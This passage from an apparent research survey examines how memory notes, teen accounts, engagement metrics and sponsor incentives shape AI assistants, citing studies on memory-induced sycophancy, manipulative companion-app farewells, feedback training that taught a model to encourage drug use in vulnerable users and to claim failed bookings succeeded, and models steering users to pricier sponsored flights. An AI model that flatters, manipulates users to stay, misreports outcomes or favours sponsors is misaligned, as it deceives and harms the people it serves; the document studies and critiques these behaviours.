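where yᵢ⁰ is the model's answer to question i with no context, ŷᵢ is the correct answer, yᵢ is the answer with context, and yᵢ* is the wrong answer that fits the user's belief. In words, it is the share of questions the model gets right on its own but then answers with the user's error. The condition after the bar excludes questions that the model couldn't answer anyway, so ordinary ignorance doesn't count as sycophancy.

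GPT-5.2 produced these rates:

| What the model received | Moral dilemmas | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

GPT-5.2 answered 94.8 per cent of the moral dilemmas correctly on its own and 55.7 per cent with Mem0's notes, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. Other models did no better. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate on the dilemmas rose from 1.6 per cent with the full conversation to 40.2 per cent with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 16.2 to 69.8 per cent.

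One dilemma shows how this happens. Mauricio has a cold and an important seminar at work. In the earlier conversation, the user said that turning up to work commitments while ill shows dedication. The assistant replied that doing so might spread the illness and lead to burnout. The user agreed about burnout but insisted that pushing through builds a stronger work ethic.

Mem0 turned this into a single note recording the user's belief that working while unwell shows dedication and resilience and sets an example. The note left out the infection risk, the burnout and the assistant's objection. When the researchers later asked what Mauricio should do, the model switched to the option that matched the user's belief, though it had chosen the right one without any notes. Its input would have included the objection if it had received the whole conversation.

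Bensal and colleagues propose that the main cause is that extraction keeps the user's error and discards the assistant's correction. They tested this by changing how the assistant behaved in the first conversation. With Mem0, sycophancy on the dilemmas barely changed, from 43.7 per cent when the assistant had agreed with the user to 42.1 per cent when it had firmly objected. With Zep, whose notes also record some of what the assistant said, it fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent. Mem0's notes followed what the user said, including retractions, and its rate dropped to 6.9 per cent when the user admitted the mistake.

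Extraction is only part of the explanation. The researchers also swapped the wording around the notes. On the dilemmas, memory notes gave a rate of 31.2 per cent under the usual memory wording and 20.0 per cent when presented as chat. The full conversation gave 21.4 per cent under the memory wording and about 6 per cent in its normal form. The wording therefore mattered about as much as the notes themselves, which fits Jain and colleagues' suspicion about instructions to personalise. On science and medicine, the notes seem to have mattered more than the wording.

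Not every switch on a moral question is clearly an error. A model that reads "user believes X" just before a dilemma might take it as a request to apply the user's values. But the dilemmas come from a collection that left out controversial norms, and none of the questions asked for the user's own view. The objection doesn't apply to the science questions, where the increase was only 1.5 to 2.6 points.

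These rates come from the default settings of three developer services in March 2026 and are not estimates for ChatGPT or any other chat app. The invented users mostly stuck to their errors, and the later question was always about the belief they had just discussed. A search through several hundred stored notes might not find the relevant one.

### Repairing the memory

The team tried three repairs, all on Mem0, the most sycophantic of the three systems. They also measured how well a model could answer factual questions about long conversations, to check that the repairs did not make the memory useless.

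| Version | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Accuracy on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| A warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extraction from the assistant's messages as well | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| A prose summary of both sides instead of extracted notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

For Mauricio's dilemma, the summary recorded that the user saw attendance as dedication and that the assistant had stressed health and the risk to others. The model kept the right answer when this summary was in the prompt. The summaries were about as short as ordinary memory notes, and their length made little difference in a separate test, so which information the software leaves out appears to matter more than how much it leaves out.

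None of the repairs is ready for a product. To include the assistant's messages, the researchers labelled them as the user's, so Mem0 often attributed both sides' views to the user. One note recorded the user as favouring breaking up by text message and also believing that people should break up in person. The summaries cannot reconcile old information with new, so contradictions would accumulate over months. Even the best version was about twice as sycophantic as the plain conversation.

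Operators may find it hard to filter out risky notes. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict which notes would turn a right answer into a wrong one, and most did little better than guessing.

Turning memory off also has a drawback. When the invented user held the correct view, notes from Mem0 led GPT-5.2 to correct its answers to 87 per cent of the dilemmas it had first got wrong. The figure is rough because there were only about ten of these, but it makes sense that accurate notes can influence a model as strongly as mistaken ones.

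### Testing histories as well as replies

In the experiment on Mauricio's dilemma, a tester reading the first conversation would have found a polite, accurate correction. The failure appeared only in the second conversation and depended on a note made between the two. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that safety tests should follow such histories from start to finish. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that build up over many acceptable replies.

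Their example is a woman who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. In each reply, the assistant acknowledges her distress and offers a plausible reading of events. Over several weeks, its notes begin to include the explanations she accepts, and other explanations come up less and less often. A grader could approve every reply without noticing the trend.

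Li and colleagues suggest varying the order in which users disclose things, the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and the topic, and checking whether the product corrects or maintains a bad pattern. They want operators to say which configuration they tested. Existing benchmarks suggest further errors to look for. *PersistBench* (2026) includes stored claims of expertise and details of a user's identity that invite flattery. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant confirms memories that are not in its store, such as a conversation that never took place.

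A test that covers six months of use could take six months, and the product would probably have changed by the end. Li and colleagues argue that the effort should match the claim, so a tool for isolated tasks needs far less testing than a personal adviser. Simulated users can speed up the search for bad patterns in the product's behaviour, but simulated distress or dependence is not evidence about real people. Monitoring real users' histories creates a privacy risk, because a system built to detect harmful patterns could store even more about the user.

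Li and colleagues worry about a loop in which a stored history changes a chatbot's replies and those replies change the user. Experiments by Bensal, Jain and Bhattacharjee and their teams show that a stored history can change a reply. They all fixed the history in advance and scored a single answer, so the answer could not influence what the user said next. There is less evidence on whether the changed replies then change the user. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. They also cite a four-week study of chatbot use that found no significant effects of the kinds of conversation it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

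### Sycophancy as evidence about manipulation

In all these experiments, the researchers measured sycophancy by counting replies that sided with the user. They did not measure whether anyone believed those replies or acted on them. "Manipulation" is too strong a word for the model's changed answer about Mauricio's seminar, because nobody stood to gain from the change, and the most likely explanation is a badly made note and the way the prompt presented it.

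The results are still relevant to manipulation because they show that a few stored facts about a person can shift a model's answer towards what that person wants to hear, which could help someone exploit them. If an operator kept flattering memory profiles because they made users stay longer, it would resemble the companion app that keeps a pleading farewell for the same reason.

Li and colleagues describe a possible sequence in which agreeable replies bring a user back, she reveals more each time, and the product eventually uses her insecurities to steer her towards a hidden goal. They treat sycophancy, manipulation and loss of privacy as distinct problems that may worsen one another, and say that existing studies do not establish the full sequence.

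A low sycophancy score does not show that a product is safe either. If the woman with the cold flat wants to wait until payday, an assistant could use its note about her money worries to frighten her into buying today. Because it would be contradicting her, it would get a perfect score on a test for excessive agreement.

### Age prediction and teenage accounts

Memory consists of many small facts about a user, while account type is a single broad label that can switch whole features on or off. Age is the best documented example. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), the company automatically moves people into a separate teenage version of ChatGPT if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18.

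*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the teenage version of ChatGPT avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* mentions extra safeguards for sensitive content, limits on some features and no advertisements. When OpenAI launched age prediction in January, the safeguards covered graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026). Parents can set quiet hours and be notified when the system detects signs of acute distress. They can also control memory, so two teenagers of the same age may have different configurations, one with memory and one without.

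Turning 18 can also change a user's configuration. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that the company is gradually introducing automatic transfers to adult accounts, which turn off the teenage protections by default. Results for the teenage version no longer apply to a user after this transfer.

The estimate of age can also be wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and that the software detects 90 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the 900 adults. It then puts 135 people in the teenage version, a third of whom are adults, and leaves ten teenagers in the adult version, where even effective teenage safeguards cannot protect them. These rates are invented, but any predictor will make both kinds of error. Help Net Security reports that ChatGPT defaults to the safer version when the evidence about age is unclear. This should leave fewer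 teenagers in the adult version but restrict more adults.

The safeguards are easier to test than the age prediction. A tester can check the safeguards by opening an account with a teenager's birthday. But the prediction also draws on how long an account has existed and how the person uses it over time, and a new account has no such record. To test the prediction, researchers would need to use accounts as teenagers do for weeks, or find volunteers of known age who agree to share the app's prediction about them.

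### What testers found with teenage accounts

The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises families on media and technology, tested ChatGPT with over 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage version launched. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute, describes the results in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. One tester posed as a 13-year-old on a new account linked to a parent's and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes, but the parent's account received no alert. A 30-minute conversation on a different account included talk of a suicide plan and also triggered no alert. Nor did an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

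Some of the other safeguards worked, but Fowler reports that others failed, including the protections meant to stop ChatGPT from doing children's homework. Fowler calls on OpenAI to restrict the product to adults until it has fixed the problems.

A few long conversations can show that alerts sometimes fail in cases that seem clear, which parents who rely on the feature need to know. They are too few to show how often alerts fail. Outsiders can't tell whether the software missed the signs or detected them and applied a higher threshold for telling a parent. Testers posing as children may also write differently from children in distress, although the testers' explicit statements should be easier to detect than a real child's hints.

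An API test would have missed this failure. An API has no parent account and sends no alerts, so an evaluator could only have graded the model's replies, which might all have been kind and sensible even though the parent was never informed.

### Plans, sign-in and country

Other account differences can matter as much as age, and they often overlap. The table lists what an operator can vary and some of what has been documented for ChatGPT.

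| Difference | What an operator can vary | On record for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Free or paid | Model, usage limits, size of memory, advertisements | Advertisements on the free plan and Go, but not on Plus |
| Consumer or business | Memory, filters, advertisements, who controls the settings | Age prediction launched on consumer plans |
| Signed in or out | Saved memory, choice of model, checks that need an account's history | Two teams, one signed out and one with Enterprise accounts, got conflicting results on the same bias test |
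| Country | Launch dates, filters, advertising rules | Age prediction came to the EU later; personalised advertisements at first left out the European Economic Area and Switzerland |

The entries on age prediction come from two sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the feature for consumer plans, and Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026) reported that the EU would get it some weeks later because of regional requirements. Until then, ChatGPT could have treated a 15-year-old in Lyon who had given a false birthday differently from a 15-year-old in Chicago who had done the same. Age prediction may not cover a 17-year-old apprentice who uses an employer's business account.

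A test can compare account types by changing one attribute at a time, though this misses effects that appear only in combination.

### One reply, several users

Even a correct age only roughly indicates how much harm a piece of advice can do. Telling a tenant to run an oil-filled radiator all evening is usually harmless, but it could be dangerous for someone who has a prepayment meter and keeps insulin in the fridge, because the credit might run out overnight and the fridge would lose power. A grader who sees only the text can't tell which case applies.

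Kempermann and colleagues measured how much this matters for the health and finance answers they had collected from three models. They asked people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, each with 14 details such as income and debts. The AI judge then scored every answer twice on the seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

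For a generic user, the replies scored about 5, which the scale defines as safe. For clients with low vulnerability, they scored 5 to 6. For clients with medium vulnerability, the score stayed about the same in finance but fell to 4 in health. For highly vulnerable clients, it fell to 3, or somewhat unsafe, in both subjects and for all three models.

The researchers tested whether users could close this gap by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five personal details to the questions and collected new replies. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below what the judge gave without a profile. Choosing the details that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than choosing those that ordinary users said they would mention. The two lists were very similar, sharing on average 4.5 of their top five details in health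 and 3.75 in finance.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size, since no experts checked the judge's scores. A judge given details of a client's debts and illnesses might also give any reply a low score, even a careful one. To test this, researchers could have a professional write advice for that client and mix it in with the models' replies. If the professional's advice also scored 3, the judge's scores would reflect the profile instead of the advice.

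Kempermann and colleagues did not test memory, but memory could supply some of the details that users leave out. A note about the insulin might turn dangerous advice about the radiator into good advice. Such notes could also make the assistant more agreeable, or help an operator decide whom to steer towards an expensive product. Whether memory makes a product safer for a vulnerable user therefore depends on how the product uses the notes, which a test of recall alone would not measure.

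## Engagement incentives in companion apps

Companion app operators usually earn more when people keep using the app, and this incentive can make a character manipulative even if nobody at the company writes a manipulative line. For example, an operator can use a stored note that a user lives alone to offer her better support or to keep her chatting past midnight.

### From a metric to a habit

An operator that wants longer conversations can end up with a character that pleads with users, in four steps:

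1. Metric: the company picks a number to represent success, such as messages per conversation or the share of users who come back after 30 days.
2. Comparison: it gives different versions of the app to random groups of users and compares the numbers. Companies call this an A/B test.
3. Selection or training: it keeps the version with the best number, or trains a model on the replies that users responded to well.
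4. Habit: whatever raised the number becomes more common. That could be wit, a better memory or guilt, and the number alone doesn't reveal which.

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, described the first three steps in a paper about its own product. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used mean conversation length as their main metric:

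MCL = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₙ|) / n,

where |Cᵢ| is the number of messages the user sends in session i. To raise it, they trained a second, smaller model on past replies from the app. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back, and as unengaging if the conversation stopped there. The main model then drafted several replies to each message (four in the first experiments), the second model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

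In A/B tests, adding a scoring model raised mean conversation length by up to 70 per cent compared with the same chatbot without it. Retention, measured over 30 days in groups of at least 10,000 new users, rose by more than 30 per cent.

Irvine and colleagues wanted to make chatbots more entertaining, and users do leave dull ones. But the labelling rule marks a reply as a failure if the character wishes the user good night and she leaves, and as a success if the character begs her to stay and she answers that she has to sleep. This follows from the rule and isn't a measured result, but a scoring model trained on these labels could learn to favour such pleas.

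Selecting among drafts can make a behaviour much more common. Suppose the main model drafts a pleading farewell one time in ten, and the scoring model always ranks pleading highest. With four drafts per reply, users would get a plea at about 34 per cent of their goodbyes (1 − 0.9⁴). An evaluator who queried the main model directly would find a rate of 10 per cent, even though its weights were the same.

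### Training on users' approval

An operator can also use feedback to change the model's weights. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used small models that are now old, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the model answered simulated users, and another language model rated the replies on the users' behalf. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

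In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. In another, they asked an assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. At first, the model behaved well in both settings. After a few rounds, the therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

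In this first experiment, every simulated therapy user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic, so the team repeated the experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background. It encouraged those users and gave the others sensible advice.

Standard tests mostly missed the change. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark often stayed the same after training. The therapy chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on all three.

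The remedies were unreliable too. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. With this filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

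The study shows that training on approval can produce manipulation aimed at a small minority of users. It can't show how often this happens in products, because no real users took part and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. To detect such manipulation, evaluators need test users who resemble that minority. Williams and colleagues point out that the most revealing test inputs are those used in training, which outsiders normally don't have.

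### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product involves ChatGPT, a general assistant that many people use for personal advice. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

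Training for this update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed memory and how recent the model's data were. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that by April the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company. Engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B testing, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

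| Check before release | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough, and none specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates | They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users liked it and returned more often | Its measures could not distinguish a helpful reply from a flattering one |
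| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers |

Users complained as soon as the update came out. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, which reduced much of the problem, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from March, was also sycophantic, but that it had gains in maths, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose.

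OpenAI called the release a mistake and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches. It had not intended to make ChatGPT flatter people, but it released the flattering version because that version did well on the metrics OpenAI used to choose between versions.

An A/B test can also miss harm to the people most at risk. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At those rates, a test on 10,000 users would include about seven people in the first group and 15 in the second. The average rating would hardly change even if the new version harmed all of them.

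In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI denied that it aims to hold people's attention. It said it cares more about whether users have done what they came for, but also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Returning users are some evidence of usefulness, but HH had also done well on this measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

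### Saying goodbye to six apps

Outsiders who study companion apps rarely have accounts like these, so they look for the resulting behaviour. Farewells are a good place to look because the user has just said she wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to software. In records from three chatbots, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

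The team then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each app, 1,200 in total, and two of them independently classified each reply. They found six tactics:

| Tactic | What the character does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
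| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the character | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Restraint | Writes as if it could physically stop the user | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

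The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies combined tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57 per cent, Replika in 31 per cent, Character.AI in 26.5 per cent and Chai in 13.5 per cent. These five apps average 37 per cent, the paper's headline figure. The sixth app, Flourish, used none in 200 replies, and including it lowers the average to 31 per cent.

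Flourish shows that a companion app can operate without these tactics. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time of the study. But it also differs from the other apps in its purpose and the character it offers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the business model.

Chai's result complicates the link between metrics and manipulation. Its operator had published a method for rewarding replies that keep people talking, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. The operator may have changed its methods in the two years between the papers. The researchers used APIs to start conversations with Chai and Flourish, the two apps with the lowest rates. Users of either app may get different farewells if the app adds something its API leaves out.

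De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training, operators' instructions or something else. On platforms where users create the characters, a possessive boyfriend character may plead because its creator wrote it that way. Some tactics are also milder than others. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", but a character that grabs the user's arm is harder to excuse. The audit's main strength is that every test used a new account or a fresh conversation, with the goodbye after only four exchanges, so these replies were not a response to months of intimacy.

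### What keeps people in the chat

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran three online experiments with more than 3,300 US adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a friendly farewell or with one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

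In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
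| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five replies kept people chatting longer than the ordinary farewell did. The paper's claim that manipulation increases activity "up to 14×" comes from the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. Time spent chatting rose by about 80 seconds. The effect might be much smaller the tenth time someone sees such a reply, but nobody has yet tested this over weeks of real use.

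Part of the measured effect may come from receiving an open-ended reply, whether or not it was manipulative, because the ordinary farewell closed the conversation while each of the others invited a response. A friendly question such as "Any plans for tonight?" might also have kept people chatting, but the experiment didn't include one.

Participants rated four feelings. Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained part of the increase in messages after all five replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither effect. Participants gave these ratings after they had finished chatting, so the explanations are less certain than the effects themselves.

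In a sample of 250 people who wrote again after a companion app replied manipulatively to their goodbye, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent answered politely. One person wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". A metric based on conversation length would count that message as engagement.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared chats of 5 and 15 minutes before the goodbye. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both, so the tactic doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship. The reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and left enjoyment almost unchanged.

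### Will unhappy customers discipline operators?

Companies that annoy their customers tend to lose them, so operators have a reason to avoid manipulation. The ratings in the table support this argument for the cruder tactics. People were much more likely to say they would quit an app, and that they would warn others about it, when its character begged or used force.

The argument fails for the most effective tactic, "One more thing", which kept people in the chat longest but did not significantly increase their intention to quit, their wish to warn others or their view that the company should be liable. Participants did recognise it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. An operator that tested for both conversation length and cancellations would tend to drop the arm-grabbing messages and keep "One more thing". However, participants were stating their intentions about an imaginary app,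 and real cancellations could differ.

ChatGPT's users have put conflicting pressures on OpenAI. Complaints from some helped get the April update withdrawn within days, but others protested when the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) put the number still using GPT-4o every day at about 100,000, or 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's daily users. Their attachment shows that the customers most attached to a product may demand more of the behaviour that worries its critics, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4o manipulated them.

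Leaving is also harder for someone who feels responsible for the character. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship without being asked. When one user suggested breaking up, the companion threatened suicide.

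The researchers recruited partly through Reddit and Discord and by contacting people who had posted about their companions, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is. It does cover the effect of a long relationship, which the farewell experiments left out. Guilt had no measurable effect on people who had known Jessie for 15 minutes, but it might affect someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

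*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which emotional reliance keeps people on an app and time on the app deepens that reliance. It also finds that AI companies rarely define addiction in a measurable way or monitor it. Without monitoring, a company would mistake a dependent user for a loyal customer. The risk of losing customers is therefore likely to protect casual users better than dependent ones.

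### Companions that help

Many people use companion apps for comfort, and there is evidence that the comfort is real. De Freitas and colleagues report that their earlier research found companions can relieve loneliness. Chen and Hiniker cite other studies in which companions gave users emotional support. They also cite a study that found unhealthy attachments, and a randomised trial in which AI relationships took time and energy away from human ones for some groups.

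The risks may be concentrated among heavy users, although the evidence doesn't establish the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. A more humanlike voice made no difference, which surprised the researchers.

A companion app can both help and manipulate its users. Someone may feel less lonely after a conversation and still resent the plea at the end. Nothing in these studies suggests that the comfort depends on the plea, and an operator could test this by removing the plea for a random half of users and comparing loneliness between the two groups. Even if users benefit on average, a minority may be harmed, such as the 2 per cent of simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit.

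Removing a feature from a companion app can also hurt people. When Replika withdrew erotic role-play, users reported reactions that resembled grief. An operator that has encouraged attachment for years can't end it suddenly without hurting attached users, which is a reason to test before release whether an app encourages attachment.

### Character.AI in court

In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, under the state's consumer protection and data protection laws. The suit alleges that the company designed its products to entice children and put engagement ahead of their well-being, and that the chatbots encourage self-harm, isolation and psychological manipulation.

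The state first published the complaint with many details blacked out, then filed an unredacted version in October. The complaint's examples date from 2025, according to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*, a Reuters report. In one, a user felt bad about their appearance, and a chatbot allegedly insulted them and recommended starvation. In another, a chatbot allegedly encouraged someone who was considering self-harm.

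These are allegations, and it isn't clear how the chats came about. According to the complaint, at least some of the users were children. Character.AI did not immediately comment on the new details. In January, it said that user safety was its highest priority and that it had gone further than the law requires by removing open-ended chats for under-18s in the United States (WKMS, *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*, 2026). It also said it was disappointed that the state had sued instead of continuing their talks.

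If the quoted chats are genuine, the product sometimes gave dangerous replies, but the chats don't show that an engagement metric caused them. Insulting customers also seems unlikely to keep them using the product. Evidence about the cause would have to come from company records, such as those showing which metrics staff were trying to improve and which versions they rejected.

In another case, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy from Florida, took his own life. His mother sued in 2024, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, according to NDTV, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, but the company says it played no part in developing the products.

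Character Technologies is now in bankruptcy proceedings, and in October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). The states consider the company's limits for minors incomplete, and say a buyer could reverse them because they are voluntary (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A buyer might also acquire users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships. A new owner could turn the app into a very different product without changing its models.

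### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, makes some safeguards compulsory for companion chatbots. As enacted, it requires an operator to:

- tell users clearly that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services
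- tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
- report each year, from July 2027, how often it has referred users to crisis services.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

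Evaluators can check several of these duties only in the finished product. A base model doesn't track how long a user has been chatting, so the operator's software has to trigger the three-hour reminder. The duties towards minors also depend on whether the operator knows a user's age, so any compliance test has to include the account's age classification.

The law doesn't restrict which metrics operators use or how characters respond to a goodbye. An app could display every required notice and still answer most goodbyes with "Before you go, I want to say one more thing."

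## Sponsor incentives

Sponsor incentives reward an operator for where users spend money after a conversation, whereas engagement incentives reward it for keeping them in the conversation. The two can favor different behavior, since the operator of a booking assistant earns no commission from a customer who chats for an hour and never buys. A sponsor incentive can also change a single recommendation, which makes its effect easier to test than a habit that builds up over months.

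### Putting a number on bias

An operator has a conflict of interest when the option that is best for the user isn't the one that pays the operator most. A simple model treats the assistant as if it gave every option a score and recommended the highest:

score = V − p + w × c

V is the option's dollar value to the user, p is its price, and c is the commission the operator would earn. The weight w is how much a dollar for the operator counts relative to a dollar for the user. At w = 0 the assistant serves only the user, and at w = 1 it weighs both equally.

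Suppose two flights are equally good, so V cancels out. One costs $400 and earns the operator no commission. The other is sponsored, costs $700 and earns the operator $60. The sponsored flight scores higher only if 60w is more than the $300 price difference, so w has to exceed 5. If the sponsored flight cost $420 instead, w would only have to exceed one third.

A test with the $700 flight therefore can't distinguish an assistant with w = 0 from one with w = 4, because both recommend the cheaper flight every time and get a perfect score. But the second would recommend the sponsor's flight whenever the price difference was under $240. Even a mild bias that cost each customer an extra $20 would cost a million customers $20 million.

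An evaluator can look for mild bias by varying the price gap between the flights. If the assistant recommends the sponsored flight until it is $90 more expensive and then switches, w is about 1.5. Real replies vary from run to run, so she would look for the gap at which the sponsored flight gets half the recommendations. She would also need paired tests with the sponsorship removed, because a model might favour a well-known airline anyway.

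### What models do when told about sponsors

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500, while alternatives with similar schedules cost $500 to $699. A model that rarely chose the sponsored flight at those prices might choose it much more often if the difference were $20.

The team tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. The system prompt put the model on a flight-booking website and named three randomly chosen airlines as sponsors. One version of the prompt asked it to "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". Two others asked it to prioritise or favour the sponsors. All three wordings were suggestions, and they made no significant difference relative to one another.

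The researchers defined seven scenarios in which the user's interests and the operator's differ. The first five involved flights, the sixth a maths problem, and the seventh a user who was short of money.

| Situation | Conduct that favours the operator | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar flights, the sponsored one about twice the price | Recommends the sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
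| The user asks to book an unsponsored flight | Brings up a sponsored one | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88% |
| The reply describes both flights | Presents the sponsored one more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast 96%, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
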